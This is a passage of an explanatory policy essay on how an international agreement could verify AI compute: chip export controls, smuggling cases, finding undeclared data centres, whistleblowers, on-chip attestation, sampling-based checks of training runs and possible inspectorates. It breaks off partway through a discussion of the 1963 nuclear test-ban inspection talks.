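Until recently, the controls had a large gap. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it apparently could rent them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

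*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, closed much of this gap when it took effect on 19 November. The bureau, which licenses exports, lists among its concerns the use of advanced AI to develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China and other restricted countries. The rule exempts the kind of recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

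The rule measures computing in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The threshold is 12 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

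TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips could do a substantial training run in a year:

750 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A company renting just under the limit could almost reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones that share work, so a customer might exceed the limit in total while staying below it at each of several unconnected sites.

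Suppliers must keep records of the ownership checks that a data centre makes on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The bureau maintains that earlier rentals of this kind were already unlawful, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable.

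Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence because of the risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement, but the shipments must still be reported every month. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. The two figures would be more useful together, because a site needs very roughly 1 MW for every 1,000 H100s. A site that declared 5,000 chips but steadily drew 10 MW would have to explain the difference.

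Direct sales to China have separate conditions. Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an independent laboratory must confirm the capabilities of the chips in every shipment, and applicants must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China.

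### Location checks in law and in practice

As of 5 December 2026, US law does not require AI chips to report their location, though the Chip Security Act would come close to requiring it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act in March by 42 votes to 0, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported that the final approval came on 3 December and that the text had changed little.

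The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals or accept periodic audits at the customer's site. The act does not require a remote off switch. Manufacturers would have to share credible information about diverted chips, and the department would write rules for reporting unapproved moves and changes of end user. It could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

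Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the Act's text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to fill the racks, or remove any that should not be there. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the objection is sound. The IAEA and the OPCW face the same problem when they decide how much notice to give before an inspection.

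The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

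On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US audits. It has not said when the requirement starts. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also visits customers to check that chips are still where they should be. The software and visits give the US government useful information, but a rival government would have little reason to trust a registry that an American company ran for American auditors.

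### Evidence of smuggling

Court cases show that controlled chips reach China. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips there, and an earlier case involved shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of the three was a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The courts have yet to rule on many of these accusations.

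The office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, about $31,250 per H100-equivalent, eight deals of $100 million would buy:

$800 million ÷ $31,250 ≈ 26,000 H100-equivalents

Smugglers charge more than the list price, so each deal may have involved fewer chips than estimated, but several networks may have made more than one deal. The estimated total would fill two data centres of 10,000 chips each, but is only about 0.1% of all the chips made. Smuggling on this scale could therefore supply a serious weapons programme without showing up in the global balance. Nobody can reliably estimate total smuggling from these cases, because nobody knows what share of smugglers the authorities catch.

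### Signs of a data centre

Tracking new chips does not find chips that disappeared before the tracking began. To find those, a government has to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated what would be visible at data centres of four sizes. The last column of the table adds to their estimates the time a site of each size would take to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of its maximum speed.

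| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How findable without concealment | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Findable | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly findable | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much harder | 290 days |
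| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Practically impossible from outside | 8 years |

Satellites can photograph a site without the host's permission. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. A 10,000-chip site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which usually stand beside much larger buildings. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A 1,000-chip site doesn't need towers because it can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket. Infrared sensors can detect the heat itself, but the smaller the site, the harder it is to distinguish its heat from that of an ordinary business.

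Joshua Clymer tested this approach with a program that classifies buildings as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Missing all four is consistent with a true detection rate as high as about 50%. The test is therefore stronger evidence that large data centres can be detected than that small ones cannot, and it covered only data centres whose owners had made no special effort to hide them.

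Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. However, their pictures show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace to these flights.

Electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared data centres, because a data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock, while offices use more electricity by day than at night. However, aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw high, steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady load of 10 MW is therefore a reason to look at a site, but it does not show that the site is a data centre. A load of 0.1 MW would not stand out among those of millions of mid-sized businesses. Inspectors would also need to get the records from the electricity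 company, and a state could withhold or falsify them. A site with its own generators might not appear in them.

Building permits, company filings, customs records and orders for transformers or cooling equipment can lead analysts to a site before it opens. Epoch AI found the data centres it studied this way, then confirmed the details with permits and satellite images. Small projects are harder to find because they file fewer documents and employ fewer people. These records are least useful in states that keep them secret.

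There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The estimate for large sites probably misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves. An agency could plausibly examine every large site individually, but not every small one.

Concealment makes all of this harder. An owner could put the chips inside a large factory or a military base, where cooling towers and a large power supply attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The range is very uncertain because there is little public research on concealment. The figure of 10,000 for ordinary sites also depends on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may find smaller sites.

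Searches for undeclared data centres work best on the training runs that matter most to treaties about very capable models. But a hidden site of 1,000 chips could still cross the European threshold in under ten months, and training spread over many small sites is even harder to detect. The limits are more serious for weapons work, because the largest open-weight models need only dozens of chips to run, and no method in the table would find a room with so few chips from outside.

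### Five hundred false leads

A search also has to cope with buildings that merely look suspicious. Suppose one hidden data centre stands among 50,000 commercial buildings. Analysts have a method that recognises a data centre 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings:

false leads ≈ 49,999 × 0.01 ≈ 500

chance that a flagged building is the hidden site ≈ 0.9 ÷ (500 + 0.9) ≈ 0.2%

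Even a seemingly accurate method would thus wrongly flag about 500 buildings in the search for one real site, and it would still have a 10% chance of missing that site. At the OPCW's pre-pandemic rate of inspections, visiting every flagged building would take about two years. By then, the hidden site's operators could have moved it or finished their work.

Analysts can shorten the list by applying a second, independent method. If it is as accurate as the first, about five false leads remain, and the chance that any one flagged building is the hidden site rises to about 14%. A third such method raises the chance to about 94%. But the hidden site stays on the list only if all three methods flag it, which happens only 73% of the time.

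Independent evidence of an undeclared data centre is hard to get. Satellite images of cooling equipment, infrared readings and power records all depend on the same heat and electricity use. All three would flag a cryptocurrency mine and might miss a data centre inside a steelworks. A customs record or a tip from an employee adds more because its errors have different causes.

### Informants and intelligence

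Smaller clusters have fainter physical signs, so a search for a covert project soon depends on people. Scher examined how governments might verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research, including when a state runs a secret programme. About half of the advances in method behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

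Scher informally ranks whistleblowers first among measures against covert projects. They would need a secure, anonymous channel and a strong reason to use it. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for informants and their families, which would matter more than money to a scientist in a closed military laboratory.

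The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which has passed the US Senate but still needs House approval, would apply the same idea to smuggling. Informants could receive 10–30% of the fines in export control cases, and the authorities would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The scheme could work well on companies that can be fined, but it would yield nothing from a foreign government's own programme.

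The size of a project matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 0.5% chance of informing an outsider in a given year, independently of the others:

chance of at least one informant = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

The chance of a leak is about 63% a year with 200 people and about 5% with 10. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how people in one laboratory influence one another, but the pattern explains why large programmes leak more often. A small team using an open-weight model to help with a weapon has few potential informants and little equipment.

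Intelligence agencies could actively seek information by following payments for rented chips, watching for unusual hiring, intercepting communications and recruiting sources inside a project. These methods resemble past searches for secret weapons programmes, but AI leaves fewer physical traces, mainly chips and data centres. Scher distinguishes surveillance of known high-risk organisations from the harder search for unknown ones. The number of people to watch is limited, since Scher estimates that tens of thousands are relevant to frontier AI development, though some of the experts in a weapons programme would be different people.

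Arms control agreements from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, and banned interference with them. An AI agreement could do the same, which would protect satellites used to look for data centres' cooling towers. But such clauses have never required a state to tolerate spies on its own territory.

Interviews, search warrants and inspections need more cooperation. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at a plant, and Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct, though its presence would also discourage the researcher from talking. For searches, an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, could approve a warrant for buildings and computers. Researchers usually keep records of their experiments,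 so a search might find evidence even after the chips were gone. Searches would need to happen at short notice, and the convention's challenge inspections are a precedent for that.

Scher also lists lie detectors and sting operations, near the bottom of the ranking. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests work as a screening tool. A sting could catch a chip owner willing to rent to an illegal project, but a state that already has its own chips would never need to rent from one.

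Human sources may also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. A secret project would then need fewer scientists who might reveal it, and agencies would have fewer people to watch. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor AI systems only on computers they have already found.

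## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors who have found a data centre and counted its chips still don't know what the chips are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a model that an agreement allows, or do work that it forbids, and the building looks much the same from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways to cheat at a declared site. The host can lie about what it ran, openly declare work that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, or leave some work out of the declaration.

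The table lists the available checks, starting with the least intrusive.

| Check | What inspectors start from | What they learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' logs | Billing and usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | In daily commercial use |
| Power sensors | Readings of electricity, heat and electromagnetic emissions | Whether the chips did more work than the declared jobs required | Coarse readings now; precise ones need research |
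| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared program | Pilot hardware |
| Bandwidth limits | Control of the cabling | That separate groups of chips cannot easily train one model together | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Signed chip reports | Certificates from security features in the chip | Which code, data and model the chip ran | Limited versions exist; secure ones are years away |
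| Repeated computations | Code, data and saved intermediate results | Whether the declared work produces the declared result | Pilot on one rack |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Physical access | Whether anyone has moved chips or tampered with equipment | As soon as the host agrees |

### Logs, power and network traffic

Cloud companies bill for computing, so they already record which chips each customer used, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the job took. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and puts these records among the few that governments could use now. Inspectors would compare the declared jobs with what the chips could have done:

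unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − declared chip-hours

A centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000 could supply about 4.3 × 10^23 operations at 40% of maximum speed. That is more than 40 times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run. But chips break down and stand idle, so the host could easily explain a 4% gap.

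The host also writes the logs. Inspectors can check whether the entries are plausible, though a careful host would invent believable ones. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, which would attract suspicion.

Power sensors make a false log easier to detect. Inspectors would estimate how much power a declared job should need and compare that with the readings. They would look for jobs that ran slower than expected, chips that drew more power than the job required, and patterns of power or heat that did not fit the declared program. These checks depend on knowing how efficiently a job should run, which is still a research problem. A host could declare a deliberately wasteful program and use the spare computing capacity for something else.

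Software can also guess the type of work from such readings. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when nobody was trying to fool them. Researchers have not systematically tested them against an owner who disguises a training run, and accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. No one has published a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Small runs can be hard to detect in a site's total power use. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would be 1.5% of the load of a 10 MW data centre. A sensor on every chip would reduce the error, but millions would have to be made and installed.

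Network taps give more detail. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors check whether the declared program would have produced it. It copies only a sample because a server connection can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but it is even faster and runs through proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign to allow tapping. Encryption would hide the content unless the host shared its keys. Even if inspectors could read the traffic, nobody yet knows how to use it to prove that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

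### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could restrict the traffic instead of watching it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still use a model to answer questions, because it would send out only text. The slow connections would hamper training a model across several groups, which would have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights, one for every weight.

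Take Llama 3.1, with its 405 billion parameters, and an outside link of one megabyte a second. At about four bytes a token, the link can carry 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for 128 chips. At two bytes a correction, a single exchange would take:

405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 810,000 seconds, or about 9 days

Ordinary training needs an exchange at every step, and a large run has many thousands of steps, so the run would never finish. Inspectors would need to control the cabling but not see any code, which makes this one of the more practical ideas for a secretive host.

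The limit weakens as developers learn to train with less communication. If a host compressed each exchange a hundredfold, the exchange would take a little over two hours, and some training methods need one only every few hundred steps. A single group of 128 H100s, running at 40% of maximum speed, could also reach the 10^24 operations at which the draft treaty bans a training run on its own in about seven and a half months. The limit deliberately allows enough communication for text, so it doesn't stop a weapons team from getting answers from a finished model.

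### Signed reports from the chip

The security features that could protect a test of a secret model could also record a chip's everyday work. They start with secure boot, which lets the chip load only system software with an approved signature. For each job, that software would record the code, data and model weights, then sign the record with a key that the owner cannot read. It would also count these signed records, so that inspectors would notice if the host threw one away.

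This check gives the most direct view of what a chip computed, but it is also the easiest to undermine, because the owner holds the chip and can take its time attacking it. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Owners can fix some flaws with new software, but removing flaws in the silicon means replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

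Each side could check chips designed by the rival's companies by taking a random sample, stripping each chip layer by layer, and using an electron microscope to compare its circuits with the published design. Manufacturers already do this to investigate faults, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the designer would have to disclose a lot of valuable information.

A simpler report would give only the number of operations. The H100 already contains counters for this, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers built them for debugging and software can access them. A purpose-built meter would take leading chip firms an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work started now, it would be in wide enough use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

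A quicker route is to put a separate secure processor beside each existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it. Some designs also slow the chip down unless it regularly receives a new licence. These designs could enforce an agreement as well as monitor it, but they would also let whoever issued the licences switch off another country's data centres. Designers have therefore proposed requiring several parties to approve any such action.

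### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can also test a declaration by doing part of the work again. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* turned this idea into a scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. It has three parts:

1. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
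2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model, so that it can show where the weights in a snapshot came from.
3. Inspectors track the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number outside the system.

Inspectors check a record by repeating a randomly chosen segment of the training run. They start from the copy of the model saved at the beginning of the segment and see whether they get the copy saved at its end. Computer scientists proposed this test, called proof-of-learning, in 2021, and Shavit later combined it with inspecting a random sample of chips. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a fairly small random sample is likely to contain traces of it.

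If a share f of the chips is misused and inspectors examine s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one misused chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

For 95% confidence of finding 1% misuse:

s = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 299

The number of chips to check is the same for a data centre of 50,000 chips as for one of a million. The formula is very close to the IAEA's rule for sampling cans of plutonium, except that the IAEA's rule adjusts for small stores. IAEA inspectors can weigh a can to find out what is missing, but chip inspectors depend on records that the host could easily have manipulated. The formula holds only if the list of chips is complete, the host cannot predict or influence which chips are selected, and a check on a misused chip always exposes the misuse.

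| What the host does | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Misuses 1% of the chips, and every check on one succeeds | 299 |
| Disguises the work so that half of the checks on misused chips fail | 598 |
| Misuses the chips a tenth of the time, when each snapshot records one random moment | 2,995 |
| Misuses only 16 chips out of 100,000 | about 18,700 |
| Keeps the misused chips off the list, or swaps them before the visit | No number is enough |

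Sampling therefore works well against a large forbidden run but poorly against a small team. The host can defeat it completely by controlling which chips inspectors see, so Shavit's scheme needs its third part, a registry that someone outside the host's control can check.

When inspectors repeat a computation, the result can differ slightly from an honest original because chips round numbers and add them up in varying order. Inspectors therefore have to allow a tolerance. A dishonest host can try to hide a false record inside that tolerance, or construct a series of saved copies that pass the test although the run never took place. Baker and colleagues propose further tests to rule out such forgeries, but it is unclear which ones would be enough. Compute accounting helps a little, because if inspectors know that nearly all the chips were busy with declared work, the host had little capacity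 left to make a forgery.

The cost depends on how finely the developer divides the run. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 10,000 segments, and inspectors repeat 299 of them on 1,000 H100s at 40% of maximum speed:

299 × 10^22 ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 7.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 87 days

With 100,000 segments it would take about nine days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many copies of the model. The repeated work must also run on machines that both sides trust, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting side would supply and operate the chips, while the host would control the surrounding room and check that almost no information beyond the verdict left the room.

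Parts of this now exist as hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot by the engineering firm Amodo that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s with DiFR, a method of comparing repeated outputs that allows for harmless numerical differences. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team attack them. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The software for signed reports has also made some progress. An open-source tool can certify which code and data produced a model, and the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in a pilot. A rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and a host that volunteers for a pilot is not trying to hide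 a weapons programme, so the attacks on Lucid's equipment are the closest yet to a realistic test.

### Inspectors in the building

Resident inspectors are the most intrusive check, but they need almost no new technology. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams were looking for a missile of known size, whereas a forbidden model can leave a data centre through a cable, so inspectors at the gate would learn much less.

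Inspectors would be more useful inside the building. They could match serial numbers to the registry, examine seals on sensors and cabling, and check the building against its plans for hidden rooms. The IAEA checks nuclear plants during construction for the same reason. Most data centres already have security cameras, and inspectors could add tamper-evident ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors would still need some of that technology, because they cannot see what a server is computing by standing beside it.

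To learn what declared chips are used for, inspectors would have to look at code and data, and governments would worry about what else the inspectors learned. One proposal would physically isolate volunteer auditors and let them send out only a few words or numbers. AI agents could do the same work and have their memories wiped afterwards, if both sides trusted the agents. American companies have taken a step towards resident evaluators by giving outside groups access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to add checkpoints that take effect when a model in training shows specified dangerous abilities. *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, in The Indian Express, notes that this is a proposal and not US regulation.

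### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group these methods, and others that rely on people, into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chip, network taps, and sensors backed by repeated computations. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could check everything that a rule on large-scale AI requires, including whether a state has hidden data centres. Satellite images, cameras and financial audits are supplementary in this scheme because a state could evade each of them fairly easily.

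A system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but unlisted work on declared chips only 30% of the time. A sensible violator would choose unlisted work, so the detection rate would be about 30%. A second, independent layer that also catches such work 30% of the time would raise the rate to 51%. Human layers also help protect the technical ones, because a state needs people to find flaws in chips or tamper with sensors, and any of them might reveal the effort. Developing a large model can also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for the first Gemini models.

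Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews at short notice, but the technical layers need much more preparation. A host could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to recognise data designed to fool a repeated computation.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates how much five years of serious effort would change.

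| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

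Harack and colleagues based their estimate for data centres on pessimistic assumptions, so it is more robust than it may look. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that better methods rapidly reduce the compute needed, that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and that a treaty has to cover even that work. Their main scheme needs simple verification devices in data centres and one data centre that both sides have checked, where inspectors can analyse the results without exposing secrets. They find weapons harder to verify because the computing happens on mobile devices that no state wants a rival to examine.

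Ansari's timetable for on-chip meters is five and a half to eight years, longer than the Oxford scheme's. The two estimates are compatible because the Oxford scheme adds devices to existing data centres rather than waiting for new chips. But Ansari notes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed, and that they depend on chip manufacturing remaining concentrated in a few companies, which may not last.

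Serious effort has hardly begun. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for secure processors in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo. The five years should therefore run from when governments start paying for the work, not from 2025.

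### The same arithmetic for vaccines and weapons

Even perfect chip checks would not identify a weapons programme, because a chip does the same kinds of calculations whether a model is helping to design a vaccine or a toxin. Power readings can suggest that a job is training, a certificate can identify the model and the data, and repeating the computation can confirm both, but none of these checks shows what the work is for.

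An agreement could ban certain material from training data, such as particular biological sequences. Inspectors who had confirmed what data a developer used could then search it for that material, and Baker and colleagues include such a ban among the rules their methods could verify. But a vaccine laboratory may need some of the same sequences, so if the search found them, someone would have to visit the laboratory to check why it used them.

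Scale is an even greater obstacle. The six layers are designed for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. Suppose a weapons team asks an existing model 500 difficult questions, and the model, one like DeepSeek-V3, works through 100,000 tokens for each:

500 × 7.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would finish the computation in about two and a half hours, or in about a day at a tenth of that speed. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Logs, power meters and random samples would not identify a few hours of work on one of those chips.

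Chip security features and network taps might eventually let inspectors know about every use of a dangerous model, including small-scale use, if these tools could keep the model encrypted and confined to approved chips. This would not work for open-weight models. For weapons work, chip checks are therefore mainly useful for establishing which large models a state has trained, and so which ones should be tested.

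### Who would inspect

Past arms control treaties offer several models for who would run these checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in 95% of the bilateral treaties in their data, the two states inspect each other. Treaties among many states use inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones. This is partly because 150 governments cannot arrange mutual visits the way two can, and partly because violators find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

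An agency modelled on the IAEA could draw on the most experience in accounting for declared stocks and evaluating a state as a whole. It would also share the IAEA's known weakness of often learning about violations from national intelligence services rather than its own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving this job to the IAEA itself. In June 2026 they proposed a new organisation that would resemble the OPCW in its dealings with industry and the test-ban organisation in its technology.

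The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization monitors for nuclear explosions with a network of 337 facilities worldwide. An AI counterpart would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked unusual or a member asked. Historically, institutional inspectors have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

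The comparison with the test-ban network is limited because the AI network would rely on data from the countries it monitors. An explosion sends shock waves through the ground to sensors in other countries, whether or not the government responsible cooperates. Figures on electricity and cloud use come from the host state and its companies, which can withhold or alter them. The AI network would work well for detecting changes in countries that report honestly, but detecting them elsewhere would also require satellites, foreign export records and intelligence.

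Staffing would also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. The OPCW makes its staff leave after seven years, so it loses experienced people. Its inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, but an AI inspectorate would have to revise its own every 6 to 24 months as the technology changed.

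The third option is a small joint secretariat of the United States and China. It could start sooner, and each side could bring its own intelligence to it, which Baker and colleagues consider a major advantage over a neutral body. But each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing secrets. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national office hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The secretariat would also have no authority over data centres in other countries, including the Southeast Asian ones that already serve Chinese customers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral arrangements will be insufficient, partly for this reason. They are probably right in the long run, but the two governments control most of the companies that an early agreement would need to cover, and states that make bilateral agreements have nearly always chosen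 to inspect each other.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a proposal from September 2026, concerns acceptable uses of AI in national security. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported on its recommendations, which came from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The article lists red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over major cyberattacks, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. These are rules of conduct for a crisis. Although the headline suggests something like the IAEA's safeguards, none of the recommendations would put an inspector or a sensor in a data centre. Neither the US nor the Chinese government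 has publicly endorsed them.

The same report identifies a practical difficulty for any joint secretariat. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, responsibility is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so the government would first have to decide which department American inspectors report to.

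## How much certainty and warning an agreement needs

Governments have to decide how much doubt about cheating they can accept, whoever employs the inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

### Three inspections or seven

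The inspections were for underground tests, which seismographs could not always distinguish from earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that a 1958 conference of experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Some signals would remain doubtful, and inspectors would have to visit the sites they came from.

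In the early 1960s, US officials wanted a nuclear test ban to allow 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written while the talks were deadlocked, gives seven as the final American demand and doubts that seismology still required that many.

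The original figure implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If inspectors had picked among them at random, their chances would have been:

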